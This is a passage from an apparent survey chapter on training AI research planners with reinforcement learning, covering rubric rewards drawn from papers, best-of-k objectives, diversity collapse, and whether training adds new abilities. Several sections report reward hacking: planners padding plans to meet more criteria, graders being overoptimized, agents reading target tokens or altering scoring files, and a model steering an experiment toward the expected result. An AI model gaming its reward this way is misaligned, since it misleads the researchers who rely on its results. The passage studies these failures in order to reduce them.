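Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

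Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. The researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, but reviewers rated both groups of projects about the same on code quality and faithfulness to the original ideas. In six AI projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human participants, which made at least one project less appealing. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions.

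The early scores mostly failed to identify the best ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were tested was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas, it was −0.32. These estimates are rough, since with 24 ideas a true correlation of 0.3 could still produce the −0.09. They also cover only one narrow kind of research and an AI model from 2024. Still, they don't support the assumption that a planner trained to get high scores from reviewers of untested ideas would produce better research.

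The reviewers' comments explain much of the problem. Before the experiments, they often assumed an idea would succeed when they judged it. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the measured performance, and they noticed missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs.

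The early reviews had combined how much a success would matter with how likely it was. Experts may be good at judging importance even if they are poor at judging likelihood. A trainer could ask them only about importance and use an experiment or an outcome predictor to assess the chance of success. Si, Hashimoto and Yang proposed part of this, reward models trained on the results of past projects, but did not train one. The taste and peer-review planners described here all learned from judgements of work that nobody had carried out.

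## Rewards from grading criteria taken from papers

A published paper describes the problem its authors faced, the method they chose and the checks they found they needed, as well as its results. Several groups have used language models to turn that information into rubrics for grading plans. Because millions of papers exist, a trainer can make tasks this way even in fields such as medicine, where letting a planner learn by trial and error would be slow and possibly dangerous.

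### From a paper to a training task

A language model reads a paper and writes a research goal and a rubric. The planner sees only the goal and writes a plan. A grader, usually another language model, then decides which of the rubric's criteria the plan meets. The reward is the share of criteria met.

Suppose a paper describes a cheap electrical sensor for measuring nitrogen in soil. The invented goal could be:

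> Find a way for farmers to measure soil nitrogen with a cheap electrical sensor. The method must work in sandy, clay and peat soils.

The rubric might have three criteria:

1. The plan covers sandy, clay and peat soils.
2. The plan corrects the sensor's readings for moisture.
3. The plan tests the sensor on fields that played no part in calibrating it.

A plan that covers all three soils and tests new fields but ignores moisture gets a reward of 0.67. If another plan in its group also accounts for moisture, GRPO makes that plan more probable. Over thousands of goals, the planner may learn more generally to account for factors that could affect a measurement.

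Rubric scores, unlike tournament win rates, can rise for the whole group, so the training curve at least shows whether plans are meeting more criteria.

### A grader that can see the criteria

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) made 6,872 training tasks from machine-learning papers. They also trained separate planners on medical papers and on preprints from eight subjects, including physics and economics. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick drafted up to three goals per paper, each with 15 criteria and a summary of the paper's solution. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to ten criteria and picked the best goal for each paper.

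The planner was a version of Qwen3-30B, and the grader was a frozen copy of the same starting model. A model can improve from its own grading because checking a plan against given criteria is easier than writing one. In the soil example, the grader only has to check whether the plan covers moisture, which the planner had to come up with itself. The grader also has the summary of the published solution.

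For each criterion, the grader checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. For instance, the plan should be specific, have no overlooked flaws and not use an approach where a cheaper one would do. A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The planner also loses a full point if its plan exceeds 750 words or has the wrong format. In early experiments without the word limit, plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria and language models tend to give long answers higher grades.

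Goel and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on a 4-billion-parameter planner, with Claude Sonnet 4 grading the results. The untrained planner met 12.0% of the criteria. Training raised that share to 29.7% with both the rubrics and the guidelines, 20.9% with the guidelines alone and 19.8% with the rubrics alone. Training the planner to imitate the solution summaries lowered the share to 3.4%, because the planner copied their style and began to miss requirements stated in the goal.

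### What experts thought of the plans

In the main test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained 30-billion-parameter planners for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, which adds up to 225 hours across all comparisons.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained planner's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
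| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would probably lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, preferring the trained planner on 31 of them. That is about what would happen if each expert independently chose the trained planner 70% of the time, whatever the goal. The study is good evidence that the plans improved on average, but the experts agreed much less about which particular plans were better.

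The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model from xAI. Experts preferred the trained planner's plans for 59.6% of goals.

In the other fields, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the plans against the rubrics, and no experts judged them. The table shows the average share of criteria met.

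| Test goals | Untrained planner | Planner trained on the same field | Planner trained on medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
| Preprints from eight subjects | 27.3% | 30.6% | 32.1% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12–22% when planners were trained and tested in the same field, with the largest gain in machine learning. The planner trained on medical papers did better on the preprints than the one trained on preprints, so the planners seem to have learned general features of a thorough plan more than knowledge of a field.

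Meeting more criteria did not always make a plan look better overall. When Goel and colleagues asked the same three models to choose between two plans, GPT-5 and Gemini chose the trained planner's plans in 56–69% of the preprint and medical comparisons, but Claude chose them in only about 29%.

### When the grader's scores stopped being reliable

During training, Goel and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the plans on a separate set of goals. Claude's scores and those from the planner's own grader rose together at first. After about 120 training steps, the planner's own grader kept giving higher scores, but Claude's no longer kept pace. The plans had begun to include superfluous details, which may have led the planner's own grader, the weaker of the two, to score them too highly. The graders differed most clearly on cost and effort, where the planner's own grader rated the plans as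 more efficient over time and Claude rated them as less efficient.

This is overoptimization. Goel and colleagues dealt with it by using the planner from step 100. The experts judged only that version, so nobody knows when the scores they gave would have started to fall. But their low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude was right about efficiency and that the problem had begun before step 100.

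But Claude agreed with the majority of experts on which of two plans was better overall only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. Using Claude's rubric scores to decide when to stop training may therefore have produced a planner whose plans Claude rates more highly than researchers do. The method also requires a grader stronger than the planner. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that developers training a frontier model would have to use human experts instead.

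### Criteria that repeat the goal

The first criterion in the soil example only repeats part of the goal, which also happens in real rubrics. One goal in the machine-learning set asks for a "fully automated" way to improve the instructions that language models read before using a tool, and the first criterion in its rubric is that the method must be fully automated. A planner could earn credit for such criteria by paraphrasing the goal.

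In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge what share of the criteria could be inferred from the goal alone. The share was 31% for Goel and colleagues' machine-learning tasks and 34% for their preprint tasks.

To reduce this leakage, *PaperGym* divides each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. A model writes the planner's question from the first two parts and a reference answer from the other two. Another model drafts some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and answer together, and the software keeps the ten most important. In the resulting 20,000 tasks, only 3.7% of criteria could be inferred from the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the criteria and measured the leakage, so an independent check would make this figure more convincing.

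Leakage is also less harmful if the grader is strict. Goel and colleagues used guidelines that reject a plan if it claims to meet a requirement without explaining how. Requirements stated in the goal belong in a rubric anyway, because planners often ignore them. The 31% therefore measures how much of the rubric a planner could guess, which is probably more than it could satisfy by paraphrasing the goal.

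Wang and colleagues used each rubric in two stages of training. In the first, called self-distillation, the planner writes a plan without seeing the rubric. A copy of the planner that sees the rubric then computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in that plan, and training moves the planner towards those probabilities, so each token gets its own feedback. The second stage is GRPO, with 70% of the reward from the paper's own criteria and 30% from general ones.

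The table shows average scores over five benchmarks, all graded by a language model.

| Size of the planner | Untrained | GRPO only | Self-distillation only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 22.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 27.8 |
| 4 billion parameters | 29.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | 33.7 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 38.6 |

These gains don't show how much separating the question from the answer helped. Measuring that would require training on the same papers with and without the separation. The closest comparison used two copies of the smallest planner, both trained by self-distillation only, one on *PaperGym* and the other on RubricHub Science, a collection in which 17% of criteria leaked. Language models judged the *PaperGym* planner's plan the best of three for 58.1% of goals, the other trained planner's for 28.2% and the untrained planner's for 13.7%. However,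 the two collections differ in more than leakage, and the *PaperGym* tasks were computer-science research plans, much like those in the test.

There was no sign in another experiment that criteria drafted from the question are harmful. A planner trained only on those criteria scored 13.2 for its methods and 10.2 for its experimental designs, compared with 12.3 and 9.3 for one trained only on criteria drafted with the answer in view. Using both kinds gave 14.2 and 10.5. The differences are small, but one would expect the opposite if leakage were the main problem.

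Keeping the question and answer apart did not prevent reward hacking either. On the machine-learning goals from Goel and colleagues, adding the GRPO stage raised the smallest planner's rubric score from 6.8 to 8.4. But when language models judged its plans against the untrained planner's on the same goals, its overall win rate fell from 73.6% to 68.2%. Its win rate rose from 63% to 80% on novelty but fell from 72% to 62% on scientific soundness. Wang and colleagues report that the planner had learned to write longer answers to match more criteria. They also note that 64% of the criteria concern the method and 36% the experiments, which favours novel methods over careful testing.

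### Grading experiments that an agent has run

A rubric can also cover the work that follows a plan. Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to replicate figures from published papers, using Replica, their collection of 310 tasks made from 100 papers. Faraday receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to produce the figure by running real experiments. It has to work out details missing from the paper. Many of the original experiments were far larger, so it also has to shrink them while preserving their purpose.

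Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the work and leaves the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's claim rather than details such as the range of an axis. Faraday never sees the rubric. The judge, also GPT-5.5, sees the missing figure and has ten minutes to inspect Faraday's work, during which it can rerun the code. It scores how well Faraday's figure matches the missing one, whether the results support the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well Faraday used its computing time, and whether Faraday was honest.

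A single judgement is noisy, so Falck and colleagues averaged three judgements of each attempt in the last part of training. When they removed the judge's weighting of individual turns from a late stage of training, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps, though they report only one run of this test.

The judge rated Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 training tasks and on 60% of 68 new tasks, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The new tasks are the fairer test, but Faraday was trained to satisfy the same kind of judge. Claude repeatedly rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions using the judge's feedback, but this barely narrowed the gap.

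Some of what Faraday did differently is easy to recognize as better science. In one task, the agent had to train a network to produce precisely timed signals, and the training failed at first. Codex, working for Faraday, started to build the network by hand instead. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5 working alone steered its network towards the expected behaviour and then selected a version that showed it.

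Human experts ranked Faraday's work above that of both frontier models in 29 of 41 comparisons. Falck and colleagues chose only cases in which the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than each rival on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that experts usually agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead. Falck and colleagues point out that it does not show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

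A second study used ten tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed. The rubric judge's rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.19, while the experts' rankings correlated with one another at 0.30. When the two judges ordered a pair of attempts differently, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance.

### A good plan unlike the published one

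In the soil example, a planner might propose drying every sample before measuring it. That would remove the moisture problem, but a literal grader would fail the plan on the second criterion because the plan makes no correction. A rubric taken from one paper can penalize a planner for solving a problem differently from the paper, even if the planner's solution is better.

Goel and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for criteria that any valid plan must meet. The experts approved 84% of the criteria, which suggests that the attempt mostly worked, but the remaining 16% is still one or two criteria in a typical list of ten. Experts may also call a criterion necessary because they haven't thought of the alternative.

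Wang and colleagues argue that a rubric allows for more plans than a single reference answer does. In their self-distillation experiments, giving the copy of the planner a rubric produced better plans than giving it the reference answer. However, their grader is also given the reference answer and told to fail any plan that lacks technical details found there, which rules out some plans the rubric would allow. The grader can accept an answer that is better than the published one, but only if it recognizes the improvement.

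Replication tasks have a related problem when the published result is wrong, because an agent that runs the experiment properly will fail to reproduce the figure and may get a low score. Falck and colleagues say they mostly avoided this by choosing well-regarded papers, and that a larger collection would need judges able to recognize results that don't replicate.

Their test of innovation shows how this could happen. They had Claude rewrite each of ten papers twice, once with a different dataset and once with a different claim, and the judge scored Faraday above GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. But many of the new claims reversed the original finding. One rewritten paper claims that a correction step in Adam, a common training algorithm, is unnecessary, although the original paper found that training could become unstable without it. An agent that found the original effect and reported it honestly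 could lose marks. Falck and colleagues caution that nobody has checked the judge against human experts on these tasks.

### Whether the plan would work

A plan for the soil sensor could meet all three criteria even if the sensor is too inaccurate to be useful, because the rubric measures whether the plan contains the right parts and nobody has to carry out the plan. The experts who compared plans for Goel and colleagues also had to guess which plans would lead to better results. In the study where researchers carried out ideas from humans and an AI agent, reviewers' earlier scores were poor predictors of which ideas would turn out well.

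Goel and colleagues agree that running the plans would be the ideal test, but argue that expert preference is a useful proxy when the planner assists a scientist, who can refine a plan and remove unnecessary steps before work starts. This defence is reasonable for a planner that offers suggestions, but weaker for an agent that runs its own plans, because unnecessary steps would then take up laboratory or computing time.

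Faraday's judge has more evidence to work with because it can examine real experiments. For four papers, the original authors also looked at one replication each. Their comments included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and a criticism that the chosen problem was "probably too easy". Neither the judge nor these authors had to assess a new research direction, since the papers already supplied the question and method.

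Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty and value to the researcher who sets the goal. They also suggest that their training may mainly bring out planning abilities the model already had, and that teaching it new ones may require algorithms that learn from the grader's written criticisms as well as its scores.

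## Whether trained planners find strategies that experts have not

Ren and colleagues are more hopeful than Goel and colleagues, and think trained planners can discover strategies that may surpass those of human experts. The evidence is easy to misread because people use "surpassing experts" to describe quite different achievements.

### Three claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
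|---|---|
| The planner beats its starting model | Both models attempt the same tasks, with the same information and the same number of tries |
| The planner beats the best human result | The same task and scoring, comparable resources, and a final test that played no part in choosing the winning plan |
| The planner finds a strategy that experts had not considered | An account of how the solution works, a search of earlier work, and experts who judge the idea to be new |

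Most experiments on trained planners compare them only with the starting model. LM2LM's planner clearly improved with training, but Lin and colleagues compared it with other language models rather than with experts. The search by Si and colleagues narrowly beat the best student on the same task, but it did not train its models. AlphaFlow is a stronger example of a new strategy because it added a second dose of a reagent that chemists had kept at low levels.

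A record score is weak evidence of a new strategy because a familiar method can also set a record if it is carried out more thoroughly. A new strategy may score badly before anyone has refined it.

### Average reward is the wrong target for discovery

Suppose policy X always gains 1, while policy Y gains 20 once in a hundred tries and otherwise gains nothing. X has the higher average, 1 against 0.2, so ordinary reinforcement learning prefers it. But a researcher who can test 128 plans and keep the best one should prefer Y, whose expected best is:

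20 × (1 − 0.99<sup>128</sup>) ≈ 14.5

X's best is still 1. Y's expected best overtakes it at only six tries.

The scale of the reward can make the problem worse. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, give the example of a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. If the fastest known kernel runs in 2,000 microseconds, getting to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but a reward equal to the inverse of the running time would rise by only about 5%.

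### Objectives that favour the best plan

Yuksekgonul and colleagues replace the average reward with what they call an entropic objective, the logarithm of the average of exp(β × R), where R is a plan's reward. Leaving out a KL penalty that they also apply, the advantage becomes:

advantage = exp(β × R) / (average of exp(β × R) in the group) − 1

This objective behaves like the average when β is close to zero and approaches the maximum as β grows. The table applies it to the earlier example of eight plans, in which four safe tweaks scored 0.50 each, three redesigns crashed and one redesign scored 0.69.

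| | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each tweak | +0.22 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of each crashed redesign | −0.55 | −0.99 |
| Advantage of the working redesign | +0.78 | +4.00 |
| Total for the tweaks | +0.87 | −1.01 |
| Total for the redesigns | −0.87 | +1.01 |

The planner moves towards tweaks at β = 2 and towards redesigns at β = 10. The switch comes at about 7.2, but this value depends on the rewards in the group. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no single β worked well across their tasks. A large value made early training unstable, and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. Their software therefore sets β separately for each starting point by limiting how far the weights can shift the policy.

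Other researchers train directly on the expected best of *k* attempts, or max@k. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of its gradient from sampled attempts. The choice of *k* also matters here. Policy X still scores higher than policy Y on max@5, but Y scores higher on max@8, by 1.55 to 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids choosing a single *k* by weighting each level of reward in inverse proportion to how often the planner reaches it. A level that the planner reaches once in a hundred tries then counts a hundred times as much as one it always reaches.

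None of these objectives can reward a success that never occurs. With policy Y, 92% of groups of eight plans contain no success, and neither do 53% of groups of 64. Training for the best result also takes more data. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that learning for the best of *k* attempts is *k* times as demanding as ordinary reinforcement learning, which is a serious drawback if every attempt is an experiment.

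### Training on a single problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the entropic objective in TTT-Discover, which trains a model while it works on one problem. The goal is a single excellent solution, so the model doesn't have to do well on average or on other problems. They started with GPT-OSS 120B and gave it 50 rounds of 512 attempts on each problem.

Most attempts start from an earlier solution rather than from scratch. The software gives priority to starting points that have led to a high maximum score, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. This lets the model build a complicated solution over many attempts.

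The table compares the results with the best human and AI results known when the work appeared, and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. Running times are in microseconds.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Untrained attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
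| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an Nvidia A100 | 4,531.5 | – | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 |
| TriMul kernel on an Nvidia H100 | 1,371.1 | – | 5,390.3 | 1,161.2 |
| Attention kernel on an AMD MI300X | 1,653.8 | – | 2,286.0 | 1,669.1 |

The method beat the best human results on several problems, though not on the attention kernel. Erdős' minimum overlap problem divides the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size and asks how rarely the most common difference between a member of one set and a member of the other can occur. On this problem, the untrained model had already broken the record by making enough attempts, and those attempts account for about two fifths of the improvement over the best human bound.

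The untrained model's kernels ran much slower than the best human entry, so the method clearly added something. But the untrained model also started from scratch on each attempt, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. OpenEvolve is a closer comparison because it reuses earlier solutions without training the model. It did worse than the full method on all three mathematics problems in the table, but many of its answers were cut off because its long prompts left too little room for them.

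There is less evidence that the strategies were new. The TriMul kernels beat the best human result with a strategy that experts already knew. The organizers of the kernel competition reviewed the kernels and found the approach "similar to the current best human solutions", but better executed. The kernels combined more of the small operations, which reduced memory traffic, and left the large matrix multiplication to an existing library. The organizers also warned that the lower numerical precision could cause instability in full-scale use.

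The mathematical results are harder to classify. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the model mostly used linear programming, following a published human approach, and then focused on the few constraints that were close to their limits. For minimum overlap, it found an asymmetric function with 600 steps, while the previous record came from a symmetric one with 95. The asymmetry may be a new idea about the problem, but the program that found it combined standard optimization methods. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the work, confirmed that the new bounds are easy to verify, but this doesn't show whether the idea behind them was new.

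In TTT-Discover, one model decides what to try and writes the whole solution. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) separates the two jobs by training a small model to choose the strategy and using a larger, frozen model to carry it out. This makes the trained model a planner in the strict sense and saves the compute needed to train the larger one.

### Detecting and reversing diversity collapse

Diversity collapse makes a planner less likely to try unusual strategies. Zou and colleagues give an example from product recommendation systems. Changing the loss function can improve the test score quickly, so a planner soon learns to propose it. Modelling each user as having several interests may gain less at first but more after further work. Training on the immediate score does little to reinforce proposals of this second strategy.

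A common remedy for collapse is a bonus for entropy, which here means the planner's uncertainty about each next token. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a fixed entropy bonus is not enough to prevent collapse. The survey also describes bonuses for final answers that the model has rarely given.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, instead wait for signs of collapse and then undo it. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images over as many as 75 tool calls. Falling entropy alone doesn't count as collapse, because a model should become more certain as it learns what works. The procedure is:

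1. Watch for a sustained fall in entropy while the reward has stopped rising.
2. Go back to the last saved version from before the fall.
3. Resume training from there with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

After one such rescue, which resumed training from step 20, the agent kept improving. But Tang and colleagues had been raising the limit on tool calls during training, and the test at step 25 allowed 75, so part of the improvement may come from the higher limit.

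Token entropy can also be a misleading warning sign. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues measured the mathematics model ProRL before and after reinforcement learning. The average entropy of its next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Its answers became much more uniform even though its wording became less predictable. Concentrating on one answer is good when only one is right, but a scientific planner that changed in the same way could propose fewer and fewer methods. Counting the kinds of method it proposes would detect this better than measuring token entropy.

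### New abilities, or existing ones made more likely

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can help a language model find solutions it couldn't already find. Their usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only raises the odds of solutions the starting model could already find, that model should catch up with the trained one as *k* grows. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, according to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026).

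Wu and colleagues looked at which questions each model solved, because a model's overall score can rise even if it stops solving some questions. They gave the models up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once. All eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained, although some differences were very small.

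On a graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions with one attempt at each and the starting model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved 100%. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

Further training does not always cause the loss. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematical dataset, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning with DAPO. Imitation maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

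These counts are less reliable at large *k*, because the tests often check only the final answer, and a model that varies its answers widely will sometimes hit the right one through bad reasoning. The starting model's answers vary more, so the counts could overstate how many problems it can solve by sound reasoning.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a trained model's behaviour is new. They ran the trained model and its starting model side by side on 120 competition problems. The starting model wrote the text, but when the two models' top choices for the next token differed, about 4% of the time, the researchers used the trained model's choice. The starting model alone solved 10.0% of the problems on average, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain.

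This supports the view that training mostly brings out existing abilities. But a few tokens can redirect a whole solution. The mixture's answers, for example, were nearly twice as long as the starting model's. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the mixture kept most of the improvement while losing less variety.

### Replies from tasks that combine several steps

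The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that join familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings, shifting the digits by one place and adding three to the first digit. Three small language models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that required a sequence of them, even with 64 attempts each.

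Two of the models still solved nothing after reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 47.6% on a single attempt. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. It improved because reinforcement learning could reward those rare successes.

Qu then showed the models 100 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the share of test problems solved within 64 attempts to 18.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 48.2%. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 64 attempts.

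Other studies also found that training needs something to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen two-part examples. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. This conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model a combination of skills it had never seen. *OMEGA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy in most settings on mathematical problems that needed a new kind of solution.

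The choice of training tasks also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with models trained on sequences of them. Training on sequences helped with both kinds of task, but training on single operations hardly helped with sequences. A planner rewarded only for isolated proposals may therefore not learn to run a whole project.

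The evidence is more favourable for agents that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the agent gained five questions and lost one after reinforcement learning. Chance alone would give a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time, so the paper's description of "substantial expansion" is too strong. Its comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating agent missed, while the reverse happened only once.

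The latest results, from November 2026, are similar on four other interactive tasks. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual steps were no better. Given the same situation in a coding task, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. After a mistake was deliberately introduced, it chose the better step 67.3% of the time and solved the problem in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had few turns in which to recover.

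In a long project, making familiar steps more reliable can look like a new ability, which may explain part of the disagreement over whether trained planners find new strategies. Each action a trained agent took was still fairly probable under the starting model, but the whole sequence was very improbable. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes all of them about once in 200 runs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes all of them in 61% of runs.

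A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so a strategy can be new only in the sense that it was previously too rare to find. What counts as too rare depends on how many experiments a scientist can run. If the starting model proposes a good plan once in 10,000 tries, 128 tries will include it about 1% of the time. If training makes the plan a hundred times more likely, the chance rises to 72%. A laboratory that can test only 128 plans would probably find it only with the trained planner. Training can also make a good plan too rare to find, which is why the losses that Wu and colleagues measured matter.

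### An agent that designed quantum-optics experiments

Researchers were training planners to look for new experiments before language models could. In *Active learning machine learns to create new quantum experiments*, Melnikov, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on a simulated optical table. The agent placed one element at a time, such as a mirror, a beam splitter or a prism, choosing from 30 possibilities. It was meant to entangle three photons, which means linking them so that they can be fully described only as a group. After each placement, the software calculated the photons' state and rewarded the agent if the state was of the desired kind.

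The agent kept a table of weights linking each arrangement to each possible next element, and raised the weights that led to a reward. After 50,000 simulated experiments, it almost always built the desired state with four elements, the fewest possible. Melnikov and colleagues then gave the agent a more complex state to build. It soon succeeded in half of its attempts, while agents without the earlier training made hardly any progress. The setups that helped were almost all versions of a parity sorter, a device physicists had designed for a different purpose.

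In a second task, the agent got a reward only for setups it had not built before. It could also save a successful combination of elements and reuse it as a single piece. It found considerably more setups than a random search that could save combinations in the same way. The ordinary parity sorter eventually stopped earning rewards, so many of the agents came to prefer a version spread across different photon paths, which physicists had only recently analysed.

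The agent beat random search and rediscovered useful techniques that nobody had told it about, but it did not find a strategy new to experts. Melnikov and colleagues say that humans had already designed all the devices they observed. An earlier program, Melvin, which combined random search with saved combinations, had led physicists to new techniques. Reinforcement learning made the search more efficient but wasn't necessary for finding them.

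### Why mathematics and program search are easier ground

All of these methods depend on trying many plans and trusting the best score. Trying many plans is often affordable in mathematics and program search. Fang and colleagues point out that generating and scoring large numbers of candidates has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Yuksekgonul and colleagues paid about $500 for a model's 25,600 attempts at a problem, or two cents each, plus the computer time for checking them. Lin and colleagues estimated that the same number of small training runs would cost more than $16 million, and even a fast automated laboratory would need more than six months to run that many experiments.

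Exact checking matters as much as cost. Anyone can recompute the bound from the 600-step function, so an improvement of 0.00005 is real. A chemist's highest measured yield, however, is partly luck. If 128 plans are equally good and each measured yield varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest measurement will be about 13 points above the true yield. An objective that favours the best plan will then give most weight to the luckiest measurement. Repeating the leading experiments exposes the mistake, but unless the chemist does this before each update, the planner may already have learned from it.

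Even programs can be hard to score when the measurement is noisy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed their attention kernels on three AMD machines, and a different kernel was fastest on each. None of the kernels was significantly faster than the best human entry.

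## How planners game the reward, and what reduces it

A plan can score higher than it deserves because of luck or flaws in the reward. Training can teach a planner to exploit those flaws.

### What counts as reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high reward without achieving the intended result. Skalse and colleagues formally define hackability as a property of the reward itself. Under their definition, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, a reward is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. Most practical rewards are hackable to some degree by this definition.

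*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) judges whether an agent hacked the reward from the record of what it did, because the score alone can't show this. An agent that trained on the test answers may report the same accuracy as one that built a better model. The paper's definition of hacking doesn't require intent to cheat, since GRPO will reinforce a mistake that happens to raise the reward as readily as a deliberate trick.

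It helps to sort hacks by where the proxy fails:

| Where the proxy fails | What can earn an undeserved reward | A case described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is incomplete | Choosing easy experiments, or reporting only the best of many results | Models passed through forbidden colour values on the way to a good match |
| The judge errs | Writing plans that are more persuasive than sound | Superfluous details raised the scores that a planner got from its own grader |
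| The agent can alter the measurement | Changing the scoring program, its inputs or the recorded result | Some ideas let a model read the tokens it was supposed to predict |

Citations are an incomplete measure of value because they also reflect fashion. Judges err when an outcome predictor overrates one kind of plan, or when a grader gives credit for paraphrasing the goal. These causes need different remedies, because locking the scoring program doesn't correct a judge's bias toward long plans, and a better judge doesn't stop an agent from writing its own results file.

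Much of the evidence comes from studies that ran existing agents without training them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes models that learn to exploit a reward during training from models that exploit a badly specified task when people use them. The second behavior may well come from the developers' earlier training, but a study that only runs agents cannot show how much more often they would exploit a reward after being trained on it.

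### The overoptimization curve

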